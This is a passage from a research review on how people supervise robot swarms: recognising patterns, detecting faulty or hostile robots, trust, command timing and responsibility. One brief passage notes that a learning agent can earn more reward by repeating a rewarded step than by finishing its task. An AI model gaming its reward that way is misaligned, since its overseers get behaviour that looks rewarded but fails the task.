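Part of the reason may be that a dispersed swarm covers a large area, so a small slip of the finger lowers the score only slightly. If the true outline is a circle with a radius of 10 metres and the drawn radius is 1 metre too short, the score is 81 per cent. With a true radius of 3 metres, the same error gives 44 per cent. Walker raises this possibility, which makes the ranking of the behaviours hard to interpret.

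Flocking is also hard to predict because the swarm can move so far. The robots started in a square 24 metres wide and could travel 30 metres during a trial, so an observer who misjudged the heading could draw an outline that missed the swarm completely. In the first 15 seconds, predictions for flocks scored 25.4 per cent, compared with 63.1 per cent for dispersion. *Human perception and prediction of robot swarm motion* reports that even when people judge the centre of a stationary swarm, the direction it appears to be heading biases their answer.

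The experiment's main purpose was to compare four displays.

| Display | What the observer saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every robot | Position and heading of all 256 robots | 50.5% |
| Ellipse | An ellipse around the swarm, a smaller one around its middle half, and a cross at the centre | 51.2% |
| Scattered leaders | A changing selection of robots from throughout the swarm | 46.9% |
| Edge leaders | Up to eight robots around the outside | 45.5% |

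Participants did as well with the ellipse as with a display of every robot, and better with either of these than with either display of leaders. Walker's analysis treats about 1,650 predictions as independent although they came from only 26 people, so the smaller differences are less certain than the statistics suggest. But there is no sign that participants did worse when they couldn't see the individual robots. The ellipse needs only 34 numbers at each update, while the full display needs 768. Seiffert and colleagues had already argued that people perceive a swarm mainly as one overall motion, so an abstract picture of it might serve as well as a picture of every member.

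The ellipse suits a task about the swarm's outline, but it would be a poor way to find out what was happening inside. If fifty robots in the middle stopped moving while the others carried on, the picture might hardly change. People can also use details that summaries leave out. In *A Turing test for collective motion* (2015), members of the public played an online game, trying to tell real fish schools from a computer model. The model statistically matched the real schools in order and cohesion, but the players could still tell them apart.

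### A few robots out of many

A handful of robots can be enough to identify a swarm's pattern, even though leaders were a poor guide to its outline. In *Limited Bandwidth Recognition of Collective Behaviors in Bio-Inspired Swarms*, Brown and Goodrich (2014) simulated 100 robots that could settle into either a flock or a torus, a ring of robots circling a common centre. They gave a simple statistical program the turning rate and number of neighbours for each of a few robots. Robots in a torus keep turning, and they have fewer neighbours because the middle of the ring is empty. In simulations with 200 robots, robots averaged 19 neighbours in a torus and 47 in a flock.

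The program was highly accurate once the pattern had formed, even with data from a single robot, but it did extremely badly five seconds after a random start. Many groups stretched out like a flock before forming a torus. Groups that would end up as flocks were often so elongated at first that their members had few neighbours, as they would in a torus. Operators can therefore misjudge a swarm if they look at it too early, which is one reason they have to learn when to leave it alone.

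Accuracy also depended on how distinct the patterns were. In another model of swarming, the torus had no large gap in the middle, and the program mistook many flocks for tori. The program needed repeated readings from more than ten robots to classify the patterns well.

No people took part in these tests. Brown, Goodrich and colleagues argue in *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction* that a person could do something similar by watching either 20 per cent of the robots for two time steps or 2 per cent for twenty. They illustrate this with plots of the robots' paths, but their support for the claim about people is their own "subjective evaluation". The program's success shows only that the necessary information is available.

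### How people judge "swarming"

Walker's participants chose between behaviours that the simulator had defined. Harvey, Merrick and Abbass (2018), in *Assessing Human Judgment of Computationally Generated Swarming Behavior*, asked the looser question of whether a motion looks like swarming. They showed 30 people 144 simulations of 100 moving dots, which used different combinations and strengths of attraction, alignment and repulsion. They defined swarming as staying clustered while moving in different directions, as a cloud of insects does, so a group that all moves one way does not count.

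Participants answered "swarming" in 73 per cent of the cases that met the definition and 13 per cent of those that did not. They were never unanimous, as the share answering "swarming" ranged from about 5 per cent to about 90 per cent across cases. Faster dots made participants more likely to answer "swarming" in cases that met the definition, but made no significant difference in the other cases.

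Harvey and colleagues conclude that people have different thresholds, and that women's are lower than men's, but the averages they report fit a difference in sensitivity better. Women recognised 88 per cent of the swarming cases and men 60 per cent. If women had just been readier to say "swarming", they should also have said it more often when it was wrong, but they did so in 11 per cent of the other cases and men in 14 per cent. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.4 for women and 1.3 for men. The study had only 13 women and 17 men, so the gap may not be typical of people in general, though Walker also found a small advantage for women.

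The participants also judged whether the dots were grouped and whether they were moving in the same direction. Judging direction took about 1.8 seconds, roughly twice as long as judging either grouping or swarming, and many people leaned towards the screen while doing it. People seem to need to watch individual dots over time to compare their headings. This fits Walker's finding that longer viewing helped people recognise flocking, the only one of the three behaviours that depends on a shared heading.

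In some simulations the dots attracted each other without any repulsion, and they collapsed into one, two or three tight clumps. Usually no more than half of the participants said these dots were grouped. Participants seem to have mistaken each clump for a single dot. Dozens of robots piled on top of one another could likewise look like one robot on a supervisor's map.

### A recognised pattern can still be wrong

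In Walker's recognition study, "flocking" was the correct answer even for a video in which 85 per cent of the robots were moving at random. A real swarm in that condition would be severely degraded, and its supervisor should be alarmed. Participants succeeded by ignoring the robots that were not following the rules. Noticing those robots is a different skill, which other researchers have tested by making part of a swarm faulty or hostile. Someone who is very good at recognising flocking despite such robots might be slow to notice that their number is increasing.

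A swarm can also form the wrong pattern when every robot is working properly. Brown and Goodrich chose settings at which a flock and a torus, in which the robots circle, were about equally likely. From 100 random starts with the same program, 47 groups became flocks and 53 became tori. A flock is useful for moving a swarm to a new place, and a torus for watching a perimeter. If the task were to cross a valley, the 53 groups that formed tori would be behaving aberrantly. An observer who recognised the torus would still have to know the task to recognise the behaviour as aberrant.

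Timing can cause a similar problem. Imran, Abdalwhab and colleagues (2026), in *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics*, ran the same behaviours on tabletop robots, small drones and human-sized mobile robots for a series of public performances. In one, Fireworks, the robots repeatedly move out from the centre and back. A cycle took 7.6 seconds on the large robots and 26.9 seconds on the drones, because the program counted control steps rather than seconds and the drones' controller ran at less than a third of the speed. Both groups were recognisably performing Fireworks, but the drones would have failed a task that required a cycle every ten seconds.

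Audiences also attached different meanings to the three groups. In questionnaires from 54 people, the tabletop robots reminded spectators of ants and fish schools and suggested cooperation, while some people saw the large robots as aggressive machines trying to dominate the human performers. The robots differed in size, sound, covering and staging as well as in movement, so it is unclear which of these caused the different reactions. But the spectators who saw aggression inferred an intention that had not been programmed.

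## Experiments on spotting faulty or hostile robots in a swarm

To tell whether a swarm is breaking down, a supervisor has to notice the robots that Walker's participants could ignore, and people seem to be much worse at this. Capiola, Johnson and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Detecting Swarm Degradation* that people are "not competent" at detecting degradation in a flock or estimating its extent. They repeated an experiment that several of them had published two years earlier and got the same result.

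### Watching a flock break up

In the original experiment, the researchers recruited people online and showed each of them 21 simulations of 30 seconds each, in random order. The robots flocked by consensus, meaning that each kept adjusting its heading to match its neighbours. A share of the robots, which varied between simulations, then stopped doing so. Participants had to judge when the degradation began and how many robots it affected, and rate their confidence.

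The share of degraded robots affected these judgements, but the researchers found no sign of the linear trend they had expected as more robots broke away.

A pattern like this can arise even if people learn nothing from watching. Suppose the true share of degraded robots ranges evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, and one participant always answers "50 per cent". The participant's error is 50 points at either extreme and zero in the middle, so the share has a large effect on accuracy, but the linear trend is zero. Real participants were probably more responsive than that, but the example shows why an effect of degradation on accuracy does not prove skill.

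Visible evidence of degradation may not increase steadily as more robots fail. When a few robots leave an orderly flock, each stands out against the rest. When most have left, they stand out less, and an observer might even mistake the few still aligned for the odd ones. The researchers also noted that differences in heading are easier to see when robots are close together. If the broken robots drift away, that cue gets weaker, although the swarm's ragged outline may provide another. Participants' written comments suggested that many used similar strategies to judge when the swarm degraded and by how much, but these strategies did not make them accurate.

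The experiment is less informative about false alarms because only one of the 21 simulations had no degraded robots. A participant who reported a degradation every time would have been right 95 per cent of the time. Each participant had only one chance to raise a false alarm about an intact swarm, which is far too few to separate their sensitivity from their readiness to report a problem.

Participants recruited online had no experience of how irregular a healthy flock normally looks, which an operator might learn over months. They also had only 30 seconds, and Walker found that people who watched a flock for longer could recognise it despite more noise. Training and more time might therefore help. Both experiments also defined degradation as robots breaking from the consensus. A search robot with a dead camera could hold its place in the flock while missing every victim it flew over, so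 an operator could not detect the fault by watching headings.

### Why recognising the flock does not help

People recognise organised motion easily, which may seem to conflict with these results. Harvey and colleagues recount that when Craig Reynolds introduced simulated flocking in 1987, viewers immediately recognised a flock, even though its dynamics were hard to quantify. Walker's participants could still identify a flock despite heavy noise.

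But because of that tolerance, an observer may say "flocking" whether 5, 25 or 50 per cent of the robots have broken away, so the answer can't be used to estimate the damage. For that, the observer has to compare the number of robots inside the pattern with the number outside it while both groups are moving. Many of Walker's participants let their eyes go out of focus, which makes the pattern easier to see but also makes it harder to count the robots that have left it.

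The timing of the degradation adds another difficulty. Walker's random robots behaved randomly from the start of each video, so participants had the whole clip to find one unchanging pattern. Participants in the degradation experiments had to notice a change in an existing pattern, and the flock might well remain recognisable afterwards.

### Counting clusters

A computer did better with the same simulations. Capiola and colleagues analysed how the simulated robots clustered and found that the clustering correlated with the swarm's reliability.

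Cluster analysis groups points that are close to one another. DBSCAN, one of the methods the 2023 paper cites, requires a distance and a minimum number of neighbours. A robot with at least that many others within that distance is a core member of a cluster. Core members within that distance of each other belong to the same cluster, along with any other robots within that distance of them. The method labels the remaining robots as noise.

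If 20 robots break away from a flock of 100, DBSCAN will eventually find a cluster of the remaining 80. It will group the other 20 into a second cluster if they all head off in the same direction, or identify them as isolated robots if each goes its own way. Both outcomes take time, because a robot has to move some distance before it leaves its cluster. A robot that travels at 1 metre per second with its heading 30 degrees off is about 2.6 metres out of place after five seconds.

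The program counts every robot at every moment and tracks the edges and middle of the swarm at the same time. People have trouble with both tasks, and may even mistake a tight clump for a single robot. The program used simulations like those the participants watched, so they could probably see at least some of the necessary information. They failed to use it, which suggests that a display could help by counting the robots for them.

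Capiola and colleagues recommend that designers consider showing such features to operators, but say that the technique needs further work before it can run in real time. It would also raise false alarms, since a healthy flock forms two clusters when it divides to pass a building. It could miss real failures too, because a flock that stops when every robot has failed may stay in a single cluster.

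### One bad drone among six

Estimating a share is hard partly because there are so many robots to watch, but people also struggle with very small groups. Pang and Liu (2020), in *Trust-Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System*, showed 50 people online videos of six simulated drones, one of which had a failing motor that constantly pushed it to one side and limited it to 40 or 70 per cent of normal speed. Participants had to say whether a fault had occurred and which drones were behaving abnormally.

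In the first task, the drones flew from one inspection site to another. 51 per cent of participants identified the group of neighbouring drones that contained the failed one, but only 11 per cent identified the failed drone directly. In the second task, the drones had to divert to a car accident. 41 per cent of participants found the failed drone through the abnormal behaviour of the drones around it, and 17 per cent through its own movement. Participants nevertheless rated identifying the failed drone as close to "easy" in both tasks.

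A faulty robot in a flock can be hard to spot because the others copy it. In the simplest flocking rule, each drone sets its velocity to the average of its own and its neighbours'. Suppose that six drones are all in range of one another, and that five are flying north when the sixth gets stuck flying east at the same speed. After one update, the five healthy drones have turned 11 degrees towards the east. After four they are flying roughly north-east, and after ten they are within about 11 degrees of due east. An observer who starts watching then sees six drones flying in nearly the same direction, with nothing to indicate which one made the others turn.

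In Pang and Liu's simulations, one failed drone turned the swarm 40 degrees off course in the first task and 19 degrees in the second, even though a leader that knew the destination pulled the swarm back towards it. *Ratio-Based Signaling for Source-Victim Separation in Swarm Fault Detection* (Cui, 2026) describes how such failures can cascade when a faulty robot impairs its neighbours and they impair others. Isolating the faulty robot first requires telling it apart from its victims, but a healthy drone that slows down to stay in contact with a faulty neighbour may look just as faulty.

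The effects of faults in a swarm become easier to see over time, even if the faulty robots do not. Pang and Liu (2020), in *Trust Repairing for Human-Swarm Cooperation in Dynamic Task Response*, ran a similar study with three tasks in sequence and one or two faulty drones out of six. Participants judged the state of the swarm correctly 55 per cent of the time in the first task, little better than chance, but 96 per cent in the second and 89 per cent in the third. Pang and Liu attribute the improvement to errors in position and direction that accumulated during the mission. Participants always saw the tasks in the same order, so practice may also have helped.

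The severity of the motor fault made little difference in that study. In the later study, it affected how often people reported a fault in the second task but not in the first. This is another sign that people were responding to what had happened to the swarm, which depends on more than the severity of the original fault.

In half of the videos, Pang and Liu's software reduced the faulty drone's influence on its neighbours, and the swarm flew almost normally. Participants were then much less likely to report a fault, although one drone still had a bad motor. This is a success for the mission, but a maintenance supervisor would have lost the main clue that a drone needed repair. Every video included a faulty drone, so the studies cannot provide a false-alarm rate for a swarm of six healthy drones.

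A related experiment asked people to pick out the leader of a flock. A leader, like a faulty drone, can be hard to find because the others follow it and come to move as it does. In *Human vs. Deep Neural Network Performance at a Leader Identification Task*, Deka, Sycara and colleagues showed each of 24 people 50 clips, 10 to 13 seconds long, of a swarm that was not designed to conceal its leader. Participants learned after each clip whether they had been right. They identified the leader 60 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for a neural network. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because people gave one answer per clip, while the network's score was the proportion of each clip during which its best guess was correct.

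In that experiment too, people's confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right. The correlation was 0.12 across all conditions, including some in which the researchers had trained the swarm to hide its leader. A supervisor who feels sure of having found the responsible robot should therefore check before shutting it down.

### Fault or attack

A supervisor who has found the aberrant robot still has to work out whether a worn part or an attacker is responsible. In *Detecting and classifying degradation in robotic swarms*, Bullock, Noyes and colleagues (2023) asked participants in an idealised search-and-rescue simulation to detect degradation in a swarm and then classify its cause as faulty or malicious robots.

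Their accuracy depended on the type of degradation. Bullock and colleagues say that detection and classification are both difficult, and expect performance to vary greatly with the task. They conclude that operators will tend to need specific training and swarms designed with the problem in mind. Hamdan and colleagues had called for such experiments, suggesting that people might react quite differently to a swarm corrupted by an enemy than to one damaged by rough terrain.

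Participants who interacted more with the swarm were not significantly more accurate. This is surprising, because intervening ought to help. A robot with a worn left wheel drifts left whichever way it is facing, whereas a hijacked one might keep heading for the same building, so an operator could distinguish them by turning the robot around. However, participants who interacted a lot may have been trying to rescue people faster rather than test the robots, and some may have intervened more because they were confused. Bullock and colleagues compared people who differed in how much they interacted, so their result does not rule out a benefit from interventions chosen to reveal the cause of a robot's behaviour.

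An attacker, unlike a mechanical fault, can also adapt to whoever is watching. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) notes that there is far less research on detecting antagonistic robots than on detecting faults, and that an antagonist can easily evade a detector built to recognise a fixed set of bad behaviours. Training operators to memorise examples of past attacks could have the same weakness.

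Bonczek, Peddi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Detection of Nonrandom Sign-Based Behavior for Resilient Coordination of Robotic Swarms* that a stealthy attack has to leave nonrandom traces to be effective. Their monitor checks the sign of each residual, the difference between a measurement and what the robot's model predicts. Ordinary noise should produce positive and negative residuals about equally often. An attacker who wants to move a drone east can keep every push small enough to pass for noise, but most of the pushes have to go east. Ten independent residuals in a row would all have the same sign by chance only once in 512 times.

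A person watching a map could hardly notice deviations that consistently go to one side, since none looks unusual on its own. Noticing them would not establish malice either, because a worn wheel also pushes a robot consistently to one side. If attacks are much rarer than faults, most accusations of malice may be wrong even when the supervisor usually classifies both correctly.

### What the robots can measure

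A human observer usually sees the robots' positions and headings, but automatic detectors can also use data the robots record, such as their commanded and achieved speeds, the readings of each sensor, and the messages they received. A measured wheel speed well below the commanded one is direct evidence of a problem, while a person who sees the robot moving slowly has to consider whether it slowed down on purpose. Other detectors use power consumption or network traffic, neither of which appears on a map.

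O'Keeffe's method stores short recordings of each robot's motion and sensor data, scores them by how they match recordings from the rest of the swarm, and flags a robot when a score passes a threshold. In simulations of up to 20 foraging robots that wore out gradually, it kept the swarm, on average, at 70 to 97 per cent of its ideal performance. O'Keeffe points out that withdrawing a robot for a trivial loss of speed wastes a useful machine, but waiting too long may leave it stranded and distort the picture of normal behaviour that the detector relies on.

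Any method that treats the majority as healthy may flag an undamaged robot as faulty if, for example, dust has slowed most of the others. In *A Distributed Approach for Fault Detection in Swarms of Robots*, Carminati, Azzalini and colleagues (2024) report that a method that learns from data gave good results in simulation regardless of the proportion of faulty robots. O'Keeffe suggests combining comparisons within the swarm with a model of how a healthy robot should behave.

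Robots have also started to recognise patterns that once required a view of the whole swarm. In *SyncSBC*, Raveendra, Mattson and Brown (2026) trained a neural network to infer the group's behaviour from a single robot's recent sensor readings. The robots then exchange their conclusions with neighbours until they agree. The experiments used three behaviours (gathering, spreading out and circling) and showed that the system could identify anomalous robots in a real swarm.

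An observer may still have the advantage of knowing what the swarm is for. Pang and Liu give the example of an ant mill, in which ants follow one another in an endless circle. The robots that Raveendra and colleagues programmed could identify such a circle, but would need to know the swarm's task to recognise the circle as a failure.

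## Experiments that compare watching with operating

Most participants in the experiments on faulty swarms could only watch. Operating a swarm might make people better judges of it, because operators see how it responds to commands and so learn what a healthy response looks like. Bullock and colleagues only compared people who interacted with a swarm to different degrees. A firmer test would compare people who operate a swarm with people who only watch. The swarm studies closest to this design measured trust, meaning how willing people were to rely on a swarm, and not whether they could tell that it had gone wrong.

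### Trust in a damaged swarm

Three linked studies asked how trust changes as more of a swarm's robots degrade. In one, published in 2020, people watched recordings of a swarm foraging for targets and then rated how willing they would be to rely on it in a future task. They were more willing to rely on swarms with 5 or 15 per cent of the robots degraded than on swarms with 20 or 50 per cent degraded.

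However, the most degraded swarms had collected the most targets, perhaps because robots that break away cover more ground. Participants knew that the swarm's job was to collect targets, but they were least willing to rely on the swarms that had done it best. That may have been reasonable, since the question was about future use and a swarm that looks faulty might fail later. But it suggests that a swarm's appearance affected people's ratings more than its results did.

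Every participant saw the same six recordings, one for each level of degradation, so anything unusual about the 20 per cent recording would look like an effect of 20 per cent degradation. The significant differences involved the 5 and 15 per cent recordings but not the 10 per cent one, so something besides the number of degraded robots may have mattered.

Hamdan and colleagues then let 23 participants steer the swarm once in each of six three-minute trials and paid them for each target. Degradation had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the swarm, how much they intended to rely on it, or how long they waited before intervening.

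| Robots degraded | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness (out of 5) | 3.67 | 3.36 | 3.27 | 3.41 | 3.12 | 3.09 |
| Intended reliance (out of 5) | 3.60 | 3.39 | 3.13 | 3.37 | 3.05 | 3.22 |
| Average wait before intervening (seconds) | 33 | 19 | 25 | 26 | 29 | 14 |

The experiment cannot establish whether operating the swarm stopped people from judging it by its appearance. The averages mostly moved in the same direction as in the 2020 experiment, and the sample was small because the pandemic cut data collection short. The researchers calculated that the experiment could reliably detect only effects that explained at least 5 per cent of the variation, but the effects they observed explained 3 to 4 per cent. Their calculation also relied on an assumption that their data did not meet. Finding a significant effect with spectators but not with operators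 does not establish that the two groups differ, which would require a direct comparison of the two effects.

Operators also did not all see the same behaviour. A swarm that changes heading five seconds after a degradation develops differently from one that carries on for a minute, so two people rating "the 25 per cent swarm" might have watched different things. The panel that announced the degradation also showed operators the targets collected, so they could easily see the swarm's results. Their experience of operating consisted of a three-minute practice run and at most six commands.

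Trust ratings were almost uncorrelated with how long people waited to intervene (−0.01). Someone who says they trust a swarm may therefore still intervene quickly, though waiting times varied so much that the study, with a sample of 23, could easily have missed a modest relationship.

*The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2024) returned to the question online and controlled for performance, measured by the number of targets collected. People were less willing to rely on swarms that were more degraded, and thought them less cohesive and worse at avoiding obstacles, finding targets and exploring efficiently. The paper connects these results to system-wide trust theory, which holds that when people see one part of a system fail, they lose trust in the other parts too. It recommends displays that show both a swarm's health and its performance, so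 that people neither abandon a damaged swarm that still works nor rely on one that is performing badly.

The simplest explanation of all three studies is that visible damage does reduce trust and that Hamdan and colleagues had too few participants to detect the effect. There is also some evidence that operators judge by appearance. *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms* (Nam, Walker and colleagues, 2020) found that people controlling swarms tended to base their decisions more on the swarm's physical characteristics than on its performance, which they could not perceive clearly. Operating a swarm does not help people judge its performance if they cannot see how well it is doing.

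### Learning when to leave a swarm alone

Neglect benevolence means that an operator leaves a swarm alone for a while after a command, because the swarm may need time to settle before it receives the next one. The name plays on "neglect tolerance", which is how long an operator can ignore an independent robot before its performance suffers.

*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012), by Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 21 people steered 40 simulated robots. Each robot's heading differed from the ordered one by a random amount, and every two seconds the robot corrected it by averaging it with its neighbours' headings. Suppose three robots are in a row and only the middle one can sense both others. The operator orders them north, but they set off 60, 0 and 30 degrees east of north. After one round of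 averaging, their headings are 30, 30 and 15 degrees, and after two they are 30, 25 and 22.5 degrees. The headings are converging, though not quite on north. Another order at this point would bring back the individual errors, and the robots would have to start averaging again.

Faults can be hard to recognise just after an order, because a healthy swarm then looks much like a degraded one, with robots heading in several directions. The operator knows about the order and can expect the disorder to pass, while an observer who does not know about it has less reason to wait. However, an observer with a log of the orders might do just as well, since the operator's advantage comes from knowing that an order was given.

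In some trials, Walker and colleagues delayed communication by ten seconds in each direction. Operators then sent about 18 heading commands instead of 28, and the swarm stayed better connected, but the operators found fewer targets, an average of 16.7 compared with 19.9 without the delay. When the display predicted where the robots would be, operators still sent only about 19 commands and the swarm was still better connected. They found 18.9 targets, which was not significantly fewer than without the delay. Sending fewer commands therefore helped the swarm stay connected, but the operators had not necessarily learned to send fewer. The delay gave them a reason to wait, since they could not see the effect of a command for 20 seconds.

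Operators developed different strategies for using rules that kept the robots a certain distance apart. Some switched the rules on early and often, and their swarms covered more ground but strayed further from the heading they were given. Others let the robots' headings settle before switching on the rules, and their swarms covered less ground. Both groups found about the same number of targets, so an observer who considered one strategy correct could easily have mistaken the other for bad control.

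An operator can sometimes get a swarm to a new goal sooner by delaying the command. For example, a swarm might move at a speed proportional to the distance left, covering a tenth of that distance per second. Just after it sets off for a point 100 metres away, the operator decides that it should stop at 50 metres instead. If the operator redirects it immediately, it slows down as it approaches and takes about 39 seconds to get within a metre of the new goal. If the operator waits about 7 seconds, the swarm reaches the 50-metre mark on its way to the old goal, and a command at that moment stops it there. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that waiting can be best for a whole class of such linear systems and gave an algorithm for calculating the best moment. They thought people had a limited ability to estimate that moment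 and suggested that software could help.

Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, asked people to redirect a swarm from one shape to another and found that they could learn to approximate the best time to send the command. People performed better when the display showed the robots' progress towards agreement. Walker concludes from this work that operators adapt over time but need help from the display to tell immediately when to send a command.

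This is the clearest evidence in the swarm studies that people learn from operating. However, they learn when to send commands, and a person could become good at that while remaining poor at spotting faulty robots. Someone who watched many commands and their results might also learn the timing without sending any.

### What watchers infer about a learning agent

People can learn a lot about how well a machine is doing just by watching it. Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025), in *Can you see how I learn?*, showed people videos of single agents learning by reinforcement (trying actions and receiving rewards). Participants had to imagine that they were teaching the agent, but could not intervene. The researchers chose this design because a teacher's feedback changes the agent's behaviour, which makes it hard to isolate what the teacher has understood. Hamdan and colleagues had the same difficulty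 when each participant's command changed the swarm.

In the first experiment, nine people thought aloud as they watched an agent learn to cross a frozen lake without falling through the ice. They made 264 statements, and nearly half were about the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions or how it learned. One participant thought the agent was trying to cross as safely as possible, but nothing in its rewards encoded safety. People who watched the agent learn in short clips made about three times as many statements as those who watched full-length videos.

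In the second experiment, 34 people watched a cleaning robot learn to cross a room without breaking vases, and a robot arm learn to push a box of medicine across a table. After each of six clips, they estimated how much of the task the robot had learned. Their estimates closely followed the robots' actual progress. They correctly rated the cleaning robot as ahead early on and the arm as ahead later.

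Participants' explanations of how the robots did it were less clearly correct. The most common explanation for a robot's decisions, with 90 mentions, was that it was aiming at an expected outcome, for instance by planning a route. Participants described the decisions as random or exploratory only 49 times. One person thought the robot had divided the room into quadrants. The cleaning robot actually used a table of values that it updated after each move, and Hilpert and colleagues suspect that people saw more deliberate strategy than there was. They did not check the explanations against the robots' internal states, so they cannot say how many were wrong.

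Participants also had help from a short introduction to reinforcement learning and a briefing on each robot's objective and rewards. It is therefore not very impressive that they named the right goals, and a supervisor who did not know the task might do worse.

A mistaken explanation of a robot's behaviour may do no harm until conditions change. Suppose a cleaning robot avoids three squares because it broke vases there during training, and an observer concludes that it knows vases are fragile. If someone moves a vase, the robot may drive into it, because it has only learned to avoid those squares. The observer would probably think the robot had developed a fault, although it was still avoiding the same squares as before. Someone allowed to operate the robot could test the explanation by moving a vase.

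But people do not always correct their misunderstandings when they can intervene. Hilpert and colleagues cite earlier research in which people teaching agents that learn from rewards used the rewards to communicate, much as they might praise a child, and kept doing so even when this hindered the agent's learning. An agent rewarded for each step in the right direction can collect more reward by going back and repeating the step than by finishing the task.

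### Taking credit and blame

Operators' own records can also affect how they judge the machine. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, reanalysed two experiments in which a simulated robot scouted dangerous buildings and advised a person whether to put on protective gear. Wearing the gear always neutralised a threat, and entering a dangerous building without it always meant a simulated death. The robot followed a script, so outcomes for people working with the same version differed only because they made different decisions about its advice.

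In both experiments, participants who made more correct choices rated the robot higher for benevolence, which included concern for their welfare. Each additional correct choice was associated with a rating about 0.13 points higher on a seven-point scale in the experiment with 24 buildings, and 0.10 points higher in the one with 45, after adjusting for the version of the robot and how often the participant followed its advice.

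In the statistical model for the longer experiment, the robot's benevolence rating rises with a person's share of correct choices and falls with their share of advice followed. Following one more correct recommendation raises both shares, so the two effects nearly cancel out (−0.02 points). Ignoring one more wrong recommendation raises the share of correct choices and lowers the share of advice followed, for a predicted rise of 0.22 points. These figures suggest that higher benevolence ratings came mostly from people who had overruled the robot's mistakes. In the shorter experiment, the predicted rises were 0.08 points for following one more correct recommendation and 0.17 points for ignoring one more wrong one.

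Gurney and colleagues suggest that people's feelings about their own success may have influenced their ratings, or that they found it more comfortable to blame the robot than themselves. The data fit both explanations. The same correlation could also arise without any bias, if people who paid closer attention made better choices and appreciated the robot's explanations more. The evidence was weaker for the ratings closest to a judgement of whether the robot was working properly. The shorter experiment had too few complete answers about the robot's ability, and in the longer one, adding people's choices and compliance to the model did not significantly improve its predictions of the ability ratings. Ratings of the robot's integrity rose with correct choices in only one of the experiments.

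Watching someone else operate a system avoids this problem but can introduce others. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2022) randomly assigned 60 engineering students to 30 pairs of one actor and one observer. The actor played a factory inspector and decided from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective, with help from a red or green light. The observer sat behind the actor and saw every rectangle, light, decision and result. Each pair worked through 100 items with a poor alert system, about as sensitive as the actor (both had a d′ of 1), and 100 with a much better one (d′ of 2.3).

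Actors and observers both recognised which alert system was better. But actors rated the poor system's ability to detect defects at about 3.7 out of 7 and their own at 4.3, although the researchers had designed the task to make the two equal. Douer and Meyer conclude from these ratings that actors tended to attribute bad outcomes to the system more than to their own limitations, but the questionnaire had no question about who was to blame.

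Observers rated the poor system 5.0 if they saw it first, but 3.6 if they had already seen the better one. Actors gave it nearly the same rating in either order. Operating the system seems to have made people's judgements steadier. It does not seem to have made them more accurate, since actors consistently underrated the system relative to themselves.

Observers also took too little account of the system when they judged how much the actor had contributed. Douer and Meyer measure the actor's contribution, which they call responsibility, by how unpredictable the actor's decisions remain once the alert is known:

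responsibility = H(decision given the alert) ÷ H(decision)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An actor who always obeys the light has a responsibility of 0 per cent, and one whose decisions are unrelated to it has 100 per cent. On average, actors scored 81 per cent with the poor system and 49 per cent with the better one, a difference of 32 percentage points. On the seven-point questionnaire, actors rated their responsibility 2.0 points lower with the better system, while observers rated it 1.1 points lower. Converted to a scale of 0 to 100 per cent, these differences are about 33 and 18 percentage points, so the actors' ratings were much closer to the measured difference. The conversion is rough because the students did not give their ratings as percentages.

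Actors should have relied on the better system even more. With the best strategy, their responsibility would have been only 12 per cent. They could describe quite well how they had used the system, but they still overruled it too often. A manager watching them might wrongly hold an operator responsible for an error after the operator had sensibly trusted a good system.

### Learning by control

A much older study comes closer to testing whether operating a system helps people notice changes in it. In *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, Kessel and Wickens (1982) had 18 people either control or monitor a moving system on a screen. When controlling the system, people were faster and more accurate at detecting changes in how it responded.

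One reason could be that they felt the change through their hands. If holding a control steady normally produces a constant speed but suddenly produces an increasing one, the person has to move the control differently. In *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens studied how this physical feedback and vision each contributed, using 16 people who either tracked a target themselves or monitored an autopilot doing it. Someone who directs a swarm by clicking on a map gets no comparable physical feedback.

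But physical feedback cannot explain all the results of the 1982 experiment. People who had learned by controlling the system were also better at detecting changes when they later only monitored it. Practice at monitoring did not make people better at detecting changes while in control. The controllers therefore seem to have learned something about the system that they could still use when monitoring it.

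This is the best evidence that experiential knowledge can improve recognition, but it comes from 18 people and one continuously controlled system. A supervisor of a machine team instead gives occasional instructions to many machines that choose their own actions. Research on pilots and drivers is also mixed on whether people detect problems better when they are in control, perhaps because controlling a vehicle takes attention away from monitoring.

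### The missing experiment

Kessel and Wickens compared how well people detect a problem after operating a system and after watching it, but none of the swarm studies has done this. An experiment could randomly divide people into pairs, as Douer and Meyer did. One member of each pair would operate a swarm for several hours while the other watched the same runs, including every command. Both would then judge the same new recordings, some of healthy swarms and some of degraded ones, with no panel to indicate the degradation. The operators' earlier commands therefore could not affect the behaviour they had to judge.

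Both members of a pair should earn the same for each correct judgement, and the runs should include enough healthy swarms to measure false alarms reliably. A third group could watch the runs without seeing the commands. If this group did worse than the other observers, part of the operators' advantage would come from knowing the commands, which a display could show to anyone.

The experiment would not need a very large sample. If observers have a d′ of 1.0 and operators 1.5, and measured scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.7, about 30 people in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, even if the analysis ignored the pairing.

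## Experiments on supervising several robots at once

A person supervising a swarm can watch one overall pattern, but when several robots each have their own task, the supervisor has to check them one after another and may be looking at a different robot when one fails. Researchers have tried to work out how many such robots one person can supervise, and what helps people notice the one that is failing.

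### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can handle. The usual model estimates it from neglect time, which is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time, which is how long the supervisor needs to correct it.

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

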